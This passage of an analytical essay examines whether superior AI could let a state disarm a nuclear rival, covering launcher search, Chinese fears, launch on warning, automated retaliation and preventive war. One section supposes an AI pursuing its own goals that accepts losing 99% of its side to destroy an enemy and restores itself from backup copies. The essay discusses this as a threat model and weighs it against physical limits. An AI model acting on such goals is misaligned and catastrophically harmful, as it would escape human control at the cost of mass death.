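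Bunn and Tsipis calculated how modest mistakes in these estimates would affect a Soviet attack with two warheads on each silo.

| What goes wrong | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% |
| Missiles are 10% less accurate | 66% |
| Missiles are 10% less reliable | 67% |
| Explosions are 25% less powerful | 66% |
| Silos are 20% stronger | 68% |
| The first explosions disrupt the second wave | 65% |
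| All of these | 45% |

Missiles have become much more accurate since then, so the percentages are out of date. The method is still useful because it covers the outcomes an attacker should fear as well as the one it should expect. Bunn and Tsipis argue that with so much at stake, a planner would want to know the worst plausible outcome, and that uncertainty about it is a strong deterrent.

AI could improve an attacker's simulations and find mistakes in its plans. It could also rehearse parts of the search in secret, for example by predicting where launchers would appear and comparing its predictions with the next satellite images. But to be 95% confident of missing no more than one target in 2,100, the attacker would need more than 6,000 independent trials without a single failure. These tests can also use only launchers that eventually come into view. A launcher that never left its tunnel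 would not count as a failure, because the attacker would not know it existed.

### Would a leader believe the AI?

Lalwani points out that to be certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were, an AI would also have to be certain that it had seen through every countermeasure. She cites Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, who has written that AI could help the side hiding its weapons design better deceptions. Geist also argues that some of the search problems may be impossible to compute even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

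*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says that people can trust AI too much or too little. Early in a technology's life, they may expect too much of it and stop checking for mistakes. Later there may be a "trust gap", in which the technology works better than they believe. Experience normally corrects both errors, but a leader has little to go on because there is no large record of nuclear attacks on which to train or test an AI.

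A small doubt about an AI's forecast can make a strike much harder to justify. Suppose the AI reports a 95% chance of success, but the president thinks there is a 20% chance that it has misjudged the problem, in which case the true figure is only 50%. The overall chance of success is then 86%, and the prize needed to justify a strike rises from about 6 to 17. The president might also wonder whether someone has planted a backdoor in the AI.

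Doubt about whether the AI has found every submarine helps to prevent war only if leaders feel it, and they may not if the AI has been right about everything else. Such a record would be good evidence of the AI's general ability but only weak evidence that it had found them all.

### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The American nuclear monopoly is the closest historical case to a decisive strategic advantage, but it was weaker than it looks. Bombs were scarce, and until mid-1948 the United States had only about 30 to 35 aircraft that could carry them. Even then, its crews could prepare just two bombs a day. By 1949 it had many more bombs, but its planners still did not think an atomic offensive would win a war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes the Harmon Report, a military study from that year of the likely effects of attacking 70 Soviet cities. The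 report concluded that the attack would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will, and might even strengthen it.

The Soviet Union could also retaliate without nuclear weapons. In November 1948, American intelligence estimated that Soviet forces could overrun all of continental Europe in about six months. Some estimates of the Soviet army were exaggerated, but Western forces were clearly too weak to stop it. In Tan's formula, the chance of decisive success was low and the damage from failure was high, even though the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons.

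Some Americans wanted to strike anyway. A board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended that the country be ready to attack before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff flagged the recommendation for President Truman and agreed that he should consider it. In 1950, after the first Soviet test, General Orvil Anderson publicly recommended preventive war and lost his post as head of the Air War College.

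Truman later wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile thinks the memoirs make the policy of the 1940s look more like the deterrence of later years than it was, since the military plans of the time were about winning a war. He thinks preventive war never became official policy partly because of the belief that America should not strike first, and partly because of doubt about what sort of threat would justify it. Truman never faced the temptation that a president with a 99% chance of success would. There were military as well as moral reasons against an attack, so it is impossible to tell whether the moral ones would have been enough.

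### Weaker targets

Small nuclear states have fewer weapons to find. If an attacker had a 99% chance of finding each launcher, it would have an 82% chance of finding all of a force of 20, compared with 37% for a force of 100. Missile defence also matters more against a small force. By the earlier calculation, the 44 American interceptors would have about a 91% chance of stopping each warhead if only a few survived. If each launcher carried one warhead and all these chances were independent, the attacker would have about a 98% chance of avoiding any nuclear explosion at home.

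Lieber and Press expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear states to widen for this reason. They also suggest that using nuclear weapons may mean mass slaughter or suicide in some nuclear rivalries but not in others (Lieber and Press, 2016). But *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that small nuclear states often depend on larger ones, as North Korea does on China for coal and food. A first strike on a small state could therefore start a war with its protector. The small state might also retaliate against a neighbour. North Korea, for example, could do terrible damage to Seoul even without a missile that can reach California.

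Another view, which *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* places at the optimistic end of the debate, is that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. Tan's formula gives this view some support. If the prize is 1.5 and the attacker puts the cost of the attack at 1 and the damage from retaliation at 100, even a 1% chance of retaliation would deter it.

A state without nuclear weapons has to rely on its conventional forces, its allies and its ability to resist occupation. This gives an attacker with superior AI much more freedom to support its conventional forces with cyber attacks, as the United States did in Caracas. But a large conventional army can still deter an attacker, as the Soviet army did in the 1940s, and a state that has one need not give way on everything. The Soviet Union avoided direct confrontation for most of the American nuclear monopoly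 and gave up its demands for an occupation zone in Japan, but it still blockaded West Berlin in 1948. When the Western airlift kept the city supplied despite the blockade, the Soviet leadership accepted defeat instead of escalating.

### Attackers that fear damage less

An attacker that expected to lose less from retaliation would accept worse odds. If the damage from retaliation counted as 10 instead of 100, the chance of success needed to justify a strike for a prize of 20 would fall from 84% to 37%. In a reply to a reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author argues that authoritarian governments would have fewer qualms than democracies about sacrificing their people, and so would need a smaller lead. This is plausible for some rulers, but a dictator whose cities are in ruins may also lose power.

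AI systems could be an extreme case. The reader suggested that an AI fighting for its own goals might accept losing 99% of its side as long as the enemy was completely destroyed, because it could restore lost systems from surviving copies and rebuild. Such an attacker would fear a few surviving warheads much less than a human government would.

Software alone could give an AI backup copies. However, those copies would need computers to run on, and computers need electricity, spare parts and chip factories. Today people run most of that industry and live in the cities that retaliation would destroy. To keep the industry running after a nuclear war, an AI would need robots that could do those people's work. Building enough robots and automated factories would be a huge physical project, and software alone could not do it.

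## Would the rival notice, and how fast could it adapt?

A rival might not notice a software-only gain until well after the attacker could use it. But a state that fears such a gain can take precautions without knowing whether one has happened. China began protecting its missiles against an American strike long before today's AI existed. Some of the quickest precautions make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

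### Visible and invisible gains

Winter-Levy pointed out that rivals can see a physical build-out but may miss a breakthrough in analysing data that a state already collects. A program can find things that people missed in satellite and sonar data without the state moving any satellites or sonar arrays.

Keeping the program secret would limit how the attacker could use it, though. If it used the program to hunt launchers in a conventional war, rivals would see how well it worked. If it sent attack submarines to check the program's reports, the other navy might notice them. Spies could also reveal the program, and a company that sells a powerful model shows the world roughly what its government might have. An attacker that wanted complete secrecy could do little more than compare the program's predictions with later images.

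The rival can't rule out that a breakthrough has happened. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that both AI progress and beliefs about it affect the risks that states take in bringing AI into their nuclear forces. A state that thinks its launchers are exposed may put its missiles on higher alert, even if it is wrong.

### Two speeds

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani compared how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage, in months or years, with how fast the threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes first, it opens a window of vulnerability, a period in which an attack on a threatened state could succeed because that state has not yet been able to protect itself.

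Let G be the time the attacker needs to turn its gain into something it can use, N the time before the rival notices, and R the time the rival then needs to respond. The window lasts

N + R − G

and there is no window if the result is zero or less. The table uses invented figures and gives the rival 12 months to respond in every case.

| Attacker's gain | Ready to use | Rival notices | Rival protected | Window |
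|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sensors, built in plain sight | Month 36 | Month 6 | Month 18 | None |
| Better software, known at once | Month 6 | Month 0 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| Better software, secret for 18 months | Month 6 | Month 18 | Month 30 | 24 months |

If the rival could respond in 6 months instead of 12, it would not be vulnerable at all in the second case. In the third case it would still be vulnerable for 18 months, because most of the delay comes before it notices the gain. A precaution already in place helps more against a secret gain than a fast reaction does. For example, a state that always keeps some launchers away from base has that protection whether or not it notices the gain.

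The attacker also has trouble telling whether its advantage still holds. A new patrol schedule or new set of codes is as hard to observe from outside as a better search program, so the rival may have already adapted without the attacker knowing.

States do not always adapt promptly. Winter-Levy cites research by Green and Long suggesting that the Soviet Union was slow to respond to American submarine tracking between the 1960s and the 1980s, though he adds that the United States never came close to a splendid first strike. He thinks a nuclear state today would have to be badly run to ignore a threat to its second-strike capability, but he doesn't rule out bureaucratic or political delays.

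### What a state can do in hours, months and years

The responses differ greatly in how long they take.

| Time needed | Possible responses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Drive launchers out of their bases, send ready submarines to sea, raise the alert level, jam or destroy satellites | An enemy may think the state is about to attack |
| Months | Change patrol areas, add decoys, disconnect networks, give commanders authority to fire | More accidents and slower communication |
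| Years | Build silos, submarines, warheads, tunnels and warning satellites | High cost, and the enemy can see it coming |

The responses that take hours are very effective against a search for launchers, as the earlier figures on dispersal showed, but they need some warning. In a surprise attack without a preceding crisis, the state would have only the missiles' flight time to respond. It also can't keep every crew in the field and every submarine at sea indefinitely, because crews need rest and equipment needs repair.

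Lalwani points out that a state could destroy or impair an enemy's satellites in a crisis and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage. This would hurt an attacker relying on software alone more than most, since that attacker has only the satellites it started with. Attacking satellites is also provocative, so a state is unlikely to do it in peacetime.

Measures that take months are probably the most useful against a software-only attacker, because they can be ready before a crisis and need little new hardware. A navy can send its submarines to different waters, and an army can move sensitive messages from computer networks to couriers. Building a larger force takes years, but it means the attacker has to succeed more times, even if each weapon is as easy to find as before.

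### Why a weaker state can lag behind in AI

The attacker has to be sure of finding nearly every weapon, so even a countermeasure that usually fails can ruin its plan. In the earlier example of 100 launchers and 10 submarines, an attacker with a 1-in-2,100 chance of missing each one had a 95% chance of finding them all. If a new countermeasure raises the chance of missing each one to 1 in 100, the chance of finding them all falls to about 33%.

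AI may also improve countermeasures, as Geist has argued, and this might offset whatever it adds to an enemy's surveillance. A state could, for example, train a classifier on pictures of its own launchers, test thousands of disguises against it and keep the ones that fool it. It could also plan the movements of decoys and real launchers so that both followed the same patterns. The state starts with a large advantage because it already knows where its launchers are, while the searcher has to find them.

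The argument is most convincing when the two sides have similar AI. A disguise that fools the weaker state's own classifier might not fool the attacker's much better one, and the weaker state has no copy of the attacker's program to test against. If the gap were very large, the weaker state would do better to rely on physical facts that better AI cannot change, such as rock, distance and missile flight time.

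Bracken (2026) has less confidence in hiding. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* goes further than his 2020 forecast and says that AI, combined with other technologies, can already track and destroy mobile targets, including submarines and many missiles. He illustrates this with the phone app that American car insurers offer, which records where a customer drives and how hard he accelerates. The company can tell from the pattern whether the customer or his teenager is driving.

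But the customer installs the app himself for a discount and has no particular reason to hide, whereas a launcher crew can leave its phones at home. Bracken's claim about present abilities also goes well beyond the public evidence on launchers and submarines. Even Bracken does not expect any technical advantage to last very long, since rivals copy it or find something better.

### What Chinese researchers fear

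China is the best current example of a state worried about this kind of gain. In November 2026 Chris Buckley of *The New York Times* reported on his review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. According to the summary in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), Chinese military researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security told the newspaper that the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry.

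Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* (2026) presents this as a cut in the time available for decisions in nuclear crises generally, but the researchers' sentence is only about American decisions. A quicker decision in Washington would not make American missiles fly faster, so Chinese leaders would still have most of the flight time to respond.

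A quicker decision would help the United States most against a launcher it had just spotted. Under the same assumptions as before (a 30-minute missile flight, a launcher moving at 40 km/h and an attacker that bombards the roads), a 15-minute decision lets the launcher travel 30 km before impact, and covering the roads takes about 84 warheads. A 30-minute decision raises that number to about 149, and a 90-second decision lowers it to about 41. Even at 41 warheads per launcher, the roughly 1,800 warheads that the United States has deployed would be enough for only 44 launchers. In a planned first strike, the president could take a week to decide, so a 90-second decision would matter only for targets that moved at the last moment.

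The studies are evidence of what Chinese researchers believe, or want their leaders to believe, not of what American AI can do. Researchers at a military academy have good reasons to dwell on the worst case, and the two researchers were writing about what the United States could do, not what it has done. There is no public evidence that the United States can make a nuclear decision in 90 seconds or keep China's launchers in continuous view. Even with its own aircraft over Iran, it had left about half the launchers there intact after five weeks.

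The United States would keep the most worrying gains secret, so a Chinese planner who waited for public proof might wait until it was too late.

### What China has built

China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) puts the current total at 620, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 600. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Since 2020 China has also built about 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields.

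Software alone could help an attacker work out which of China's 320 missile silos are loaded. An attacker does not need AI to find the silos, but if it cannot tell which ones hold missiles, it has to hit them all. At two warheads each, that would take 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States has deployed. The Pentagon thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 of the silos, according to Erickson (2025), in *The Pentagon's New China Report*. If AI could identify 100 loaded silos from the movements of lorries and guards, 200 warheads might be enough. China could respond by sending lorries and guards to the empty ones.

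China is also improving its forces at sea. On 6 July 2026 it fired a missile from a submarine to a point in the Pacific more than 7,200 km away. Kristensen and colleagues say it was probably a JL-2, which could hit Alaska or Hawaii if fired from close to the Chinese coast, but none of the other 48 states. The Pentagon estimates that the longer-range JL-3 has already replaced the JL-2 on China's deployed submarines. Longer range lets submarines stay in waters that their own side defends, as it did for the Soviet navy. Zhang still counts the submarine force among the limits on China's build-up.

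Drawing on Chinese-language sources, Zhang argues that China began the build-up mainly because it was concerned about whether its forces would survive American counterforce attacks and missile defences. Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary after 2011, and they set the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015–16. That was before today's AI, and about a decade before the Pentagon reported that China had loaded more than 100 of the new silos. A state that waited for an AI breakthrough before starting the same programme would be very late. China started early for other reasons, so it already has a partial defence against a threat that may not exist yet.

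Another explanation is more political. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, the China specialist Tong Zhao thinks the build-up came largely from Beijing's belief that China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness. He also thinks Beijing wanted to undermine American confidence more broadly. If Zhao is right, the build-up is weaker evidence of how states respond to a technical threat, though the extra missiles protect China whatever its motive.

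Stanciuc reports that China is itself testing AI to help its missiles evade defences, which would make it harder for an attacker to intercept those that survived a first strike.

### Launch on warning

The silos' locations are known, so China has a reason to fire the missiles in them before enemy warheads arrive. The Pentagon thinks China is preparing to do this. According to Erickson, the Pentagon says that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. (These 90 seconds are unrelated to the American decision time that the Chinese researchers fear.) In December 2024, China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which suggests that it could fire missiles from many silos quickly.

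If an American missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the alert takes 4, Chinese leaders and crews have 26 minutes to decide and launch. If the missile comes from a submarine and takes 14 minutes, they have 10.

How far China has moved towards launch on warning is uncertain. In testimony to Congress for the US Air Force, Gebara (2026) described a policy shift in that direction. The Arms Control Association notes that China, in its own arms control document, refers to improving early warning and rapid response, which falls short of confirming the Pentagon's claim. A state can build fast warning systems without deciding to fire on warning, but once it has them, it could make that decision in minutes.

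Launch on warning is a strong counter to better search software, because an attacker gains nothing from finding a launcher whose missile has already been fired. But retaliation then depends on satellites, radars and communications, which an attacker with superior AI may be able to disrupt, so a state that adopts this policy because its launchers have become easier to find may be replacing one weakness with another.

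Launch on warning also makes false alarms far more dangerous. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the night of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system wrongly indicated an American attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was mistaken and did not report an attack to his superiors. As a rough illustration, if a system produced one convincing false alarm every five years, and each had a 2% chance of leading to a launch, the chance of an accidental nuclear war over 20 years would be about 8%. The state would be safer without launch on warning unless the policy reduced the risk of a deliberate first strike by more than that.

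AI might prevent some false alarms by checking more data, but it could also make others more convincing. Al Bayan describes a 2026 study in which researchers at two Chinese military institutes warned that AI could amplify false or misleading data during a crisis and lead commanders into catastrophic decisions. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, argues that keeping a human in charge is necessary but not enough, since nuclear states have not agreed on what that means or how to enforce it. Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. That is easier for a state whose submarines are safe than for one that has just learned its launchers are visible, and the exposed state is the most likely to want to be able to launch quickly.

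### Delegated authority

A state that fears losing its leaders or communications can let local commanders fire without a new order. This at least partly defeats an attack on the command system. A government can do it quickly because it mainly needs new instructions and codes. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances.

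Winter-Levy says that delegating launch authority, driving launchers faster and sending fewer radio messages all help protect a second strike but raise the risk of accidents. With delegation, the risk grows with the number of people who can fire. If each of 20 commanders had a 1-in-1,000 chance of launching by mistake during a crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 2%.

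AI could make the commanders' decision harder. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. A submarine captain who had lost contact with headquarters would know even less than officials in the capital.

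### Automated nuclear threats

Automation takes delegation further by letting a computer fire if certain conditions hold. A state that already had suitable sensors and missiles could respond to a software-only threat in this way by changing only its own software. Perimeter was a partial version. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call Perimeter fundamentally defensive and note that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued for an American equivalent.

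AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that states are unlikely to let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because an enemy might manipulate the system's inputs, there are no data from past nuclear wars to train it on, and laws and international agreements are obstacles. These are good reasons for caution, but a state that expected to lose its whole arsenal might accept a badly tested system.

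Schwartz and Horowitz also worry that leaders will be tempted to use automation to make threats. A leader's threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe when the other side could retaliate. A computer doesn't fear retaliation, so a leader who hands it the decision might be more convincing.

They tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

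| Study | Participants | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (September 2023) | 800 members of the public | Each person read one version, which stated whether Putin or a computer would decide |
| 2 (February 2024) | About 1,060 members of the public | The same, without the sentence about who would make the final decision |
| 3 (October 2024) | 117 members of Parliament | Each MP read both versions, worded as in Study 2, in random order |

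In the first study, people who read about the automated threat put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon 12.3 percentage points higher than people who read about the ordinary threat. In the automated group, 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% in the ordinary group. But 42% to 47% supported defying it, depending on the version. Automation therefore made some people more cautious but did not come close to making Britain as a whole back down.

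All three studies produced some evidence that automation makes threats more believable or more effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". The first study had the strongest wording, which may have made the effect easier to find. Members of the public, but not MPs, also thought an automated system was more likely to cause an accidental launch. That fear may help someone making a threat, since a frightened opponent is more likely to give way.

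The experiments concern an aggressor trying to keep others out of a war. A state that fears a disarming strike would instead threaten to retaliate if attacked, and most people would already find that threat fairly believable. Automation would do more to ensure that the state retaliated even if its leaders were dead than to convince anyone that they wanted to retaliate.

A government would also have to convince the enemy that the system existed and was switched on. In the experiments, intelligence agencies had settled that question. In a real crisis, a government could be bluffing about having the system, or could announce it but secretly leave it off for fear of an accident. An attacker with far better AI might break into the network to find out, and might then also be able to switch the system off.

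## How short could the lag become, and how would that change the incentive to attack?

The lag could shrink to days for a cyber attack on an ordinary network, but disarming a large nuclear power would probably still take years. AI can speed up research and analysis much more than access, testing and construction. A shorter lag would give a rival less time to respond once the lead appeared, and therefore more reason to attack the AI project before it succeeded.

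### The parts of the lag

A state with superior AI may have to do five things before it can use that AI against a rival. It has to develop the capability, for example a program that recognises launchers in radar images, and obtain data for the program or access to the rival's networks. It has to connect the program to its forces so that a sighting reaches a missile crew in time, and armed forces are often slow to adopt new tools. It has to check that everything works, and it needs new hardware if its existing equipment is not good enough.

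Suppose a software-only project takes 24 months: 12 to develop the software, 4 to get data, 3 to connect the software to the forces and 5 to check it. If AI makes development a hundred times faster, that step takes less than four days, but the lag is still just over a year. If AI also makes getting data and connecting the software ten times faster, the lag falls to just under six months, five of them spent on checks.

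This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took. Pimpale applies it to weapons research. However capable the AI became, there would be a limit to how fast people could run experiments, and the AI would have to wait for the results.

A state can do some of the work before it has superior AI. Its hackers may already be inside the rival's networks, and its navy may have decades of sonar recordings that nobody has fully analysed. If the state in the example had already gathered its data and connected its forces, the lag would be about five months. If it also skipped the checks, the lag would be four days, but its leaders would be relying on an untested program.

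The minimum lag therefore depends partly on how certain the attacker must be that the attack will work. A blackout may still be useful even if it fails in one town out of ten, whereas missing a single submarine may make a first strike a disaster.

The last column of the table gives rough estimates, not measurements.

| Route | What AI could shorten | What would remain | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
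| Finding mobile launchers | Writing search programs, reading images, combining reports | Gaps in satellite coverage, tracking the whole force, missile flight time | Months for a small force, years for a large one |
| Finding missile submarines | Writing sonar programs, rejecting false alarms | Collecting recordings from defended waters, searching at sea, building sensors | Months at a strait with sensors, years or more in the open ocean |
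| Cyber attack | Finding flaws, learning a network | Getting into closed networks, staying hidden, striking on schedule | Hours to weeks for ordinary networks, months or more for military ones |
| Disabling nuclear command | Finding flaws that several systems share | Gaining access, learning secret details, doing without a full test | Months to years, and perhaps never reliable |
| Persuasion | Writing arguments, imitating voices | Reaching leaders, gaining trust, repeating the message | Minutes for a forgery, years to change an elite's views |

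The lag can remain long even when one part of it is close to zero. An AI might write a better sonar program overnight, and a navy might run it on existing equipment the next day. But in the earlier example of a search in defended waters, a 5 dB improvement would only cut the average time to find one submarine from 63 days to about 35.

A disarming strike also needs several routes to work at once, so its lag is that of the slowest route. If an attacker could find the launchers after six months but the submarines only after five years, it would have to wait five years or strike without knowing where the submarines were.

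### What different forecasts assume

Some forecasters expect AI to produce decisive breakthroughs soon after it surpasses people. In Goldstein and Salib's account, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligent AI could use sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. A breakthrough this sudden would depend on a fast takeoff, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that the leader pulls far ahead within months.

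It also assumes a lot of drones. According to *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026), Ukraine makes 10,000 to 20,000 a day, and a Pentagon plan from December 2025 aimed for 300,000 by 2027. Even at 20,000 a day, making a billion drones would take about 137 years. AI might find a much faster way to make them, but that would still be a physical build-out.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times the usual speed, the average major American weapon programme would deliver in about 14 months rather than 12 years. But factories, flight tests and contracts would all have to speed up as much as research,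 and AI experts don't necessarily know how fast those could go.

Pimpale thinks AI could threaten nuclear deterrence even in a slow takeoff. He sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038 and assumes that AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace. By then AI does most programming and routine office work but is not necessarily superintelligent. The danger is still the build-out of cheap hardware described earlier.

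Pimpale's prediction that hardware costs will fall tenfold depends on how much of the cost is intellectual work. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28–48% of spending, and sales and administration for another 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% pays for making and launching the products. If AI eliminated all the research, sales and administrative costs, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to cut the cost of making and launching by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

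Pimpale argues that much of this remaining cost also pays for intellectual work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Research and testing make up most of the difference. AI could design the tests and write the reports, but somebody would still have to run the tests on the device.

Even a tenfold saving might not be enough for missile defence. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. A tenfold saving would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, a hundredfold saving, the defender could easily afford to outbuild the attacker.

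The lead also has to last long enough for the state to use it. Pimpale estimates that the United States is currently about seven months ahead of China, and he allows two to five years for the build-out. The lead might grow, partly because governments may stop researchers from carrying secrets between companies. If it stayed at seven months, China would match the AI the United States started with long before the United States finished building.

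Others expect physics, testing and politics to keep the lag long. In an essay in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that there will almost always be a delay between an AI's idea and its military use. An AI might design an excellent drone swarm, but people would still have to set up factories, train with the drones and settle thousands of small disagreements. Fearon intends his argument to cover everything from today's models to superintelligence, so it doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff.

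Fearon also points out that some information does not exist until somebody creates it. If a general decides where to attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can work out the target in advance. A submarine captain could choose a patrol route the same way, and the searcher would then have to wait for evidence of where the submarine had gone.

Fearon does allow for one short-term danger. An AI that could find every intrusion in its own side's networks while disabling the rival's military communications might greatly strengthen a conventional attack, although he doesn't know whether this is realistic. A short lag is probably easiest to imagine in this case, because the attacker would not have to find every nuclear weapon.

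Rendall and colleagues are less willing to set limits. They suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to be certain that the lag will stay long, but not evidence that it will be short. Fearon replies to such arguments that if AI can do anything physics allows, there is no limit to the threats one can imagine and no sensible way to prepare for them.

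### Why a weakening state might fight now

A state that expects to become much weaker may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this preventive war and often explain it by the commitment problem, which James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell later developed. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would normally do better to agree on a settlement that reflects who would win. But a rising state can't bind itself to keep the settlement once it is stronger, and no court can force it to.

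Suppose two states are dividing something that yields 10 a year. Fighting today would be worth 40 to the weaker state, after allowing for the cost of war and the chance of defeat. Once the stronger state's AI is ready, fighting would be worth only 8 to the weaker state, and the stronger state would have no reason to offer it more than 8.

If the change takes one year, the weaker state loses 32 by waiting. The stronger state can hand over at most 10 during that year, so the weaker one does better by fighting. If the change takes ten years, the weaker state loses only 3.2 by waiting one year, and the stronger state can easily make up for that. Large, sudden shifts in power are therefore harder to get through peacefully than gradual ones.

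Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply this reasoning to AI. They think preventive war is particularly plausible if a state will not, or cannot, credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. Such a promise would be hard to check. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, doubts that outsiders could tell from visible signs alone whether a data centre was doing civilian or military work. He thinks special hardware that reports how it is used might help, but someone would have to develop and install it first.

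### Attacking before or after the lead appears

If a lead in AI takes years to become usable, a rival can wait to see whether the leader builds something dangerous. If the lag is close to zero, the rival can't wait, and using force to prevent domination means attacking the AI project itself.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader's AI project will let the leader dominate it, and it counts being dominated as a loss of 100. An attack would bring the rival a loss of 20, including the risk of escalation, and would have an 80% chance of preventing domination.

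| Rival's choice | Expected loss with a long lag | Expected loss with a lag near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Never attack | 30 | 30 |
| Attack the project now | 26 | 26 |
| Wait, and attack only if the danger proves real | 12 | Not possible |

The rival's expected loss from attacking now is 26, made up of 20 for the attack itself and 6 for the chance that the project is dangerous and the attack fails. With a long lag, the rival is far better off waiting, because it can attack only if the project turns out to be dangerous, and there is a 70% chance that it never attacks. With a lag near zero, it can't wait for proof that the project is dangerous, and attacking now is slightly better than doing nothing.

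This assumes that a later attack would work as well as an early one, though waiting is still better as long as the later attack has more than about a one-in-three chance of success. Pimpale warns that sabotaging AI works only if done early, because a leader far enough ahead will already have trained very capable models. But during a build-out, a rival can also attack factories, rockets and half-finished satellites. A software-only route offers few new targets apart from computers, and the leader can keep copies of its models elsewhere.

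The incentive to attack depends heavily on the harm the rival risks by attacking. If the 20 stands for a 20% chance of a nuclear war in which the rival would lose 100, a 50% chance would raise the expected loss from attacking now to 56. Doing nothing would then be much better, even with no lag.

A short lag could tempt the leader too. If its lead lasts seven months and the lag is three, it has four months to use its advantage before the rival catches up. With a two-year lag, the rival catches up before the leader has an advantage to use. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a state with AGI might want to attack before its rivals develop their own. Against nuclear powers, however, it would still have to be nearly certain of preventing retaliation.

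### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks and two technology executives, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, propose using the threat of sabotage to deter any state from seeking AI dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. In Delaney's summary of the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers would fear for their survival if a rival developed superintelligence alone, so they would stop it with cyber attacks on its data centres, or even physical strikes on its computers and power supplies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

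The threat works only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time, which is harder if the lag is short. They would have to act before the AI showed what it could do, when the evidence was weakest. Large data centres are hard to hide, but Brundage notes that better algorithms can get more out of the same computers. A rival that watched only the data centres could therefore miss a breakthrough.

Announcing what would trigger an attack would make the threat more believable. But Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who also contributed to the Perry World House collection, points out that a precise limit lets an opponent safely go right up to it. If the limit were a certain amount of computing power, for example, a state could stay just below it and improve its algorithms instead.

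Rivals also have to be able to do enough damage. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyber attacks could stop an AI programme. Mueller thinks crippling the large American AI industry with physical attacks would take far more than a few small strikes, and the risk of nuclear retaliation may deter an attack on that scale. Small acts of sabotage would be easier to hide or deny but would probably do less harm. MAIM therefore works best if some form of sabotage could stop a project without starting a war, and nobody has shown that one exists.

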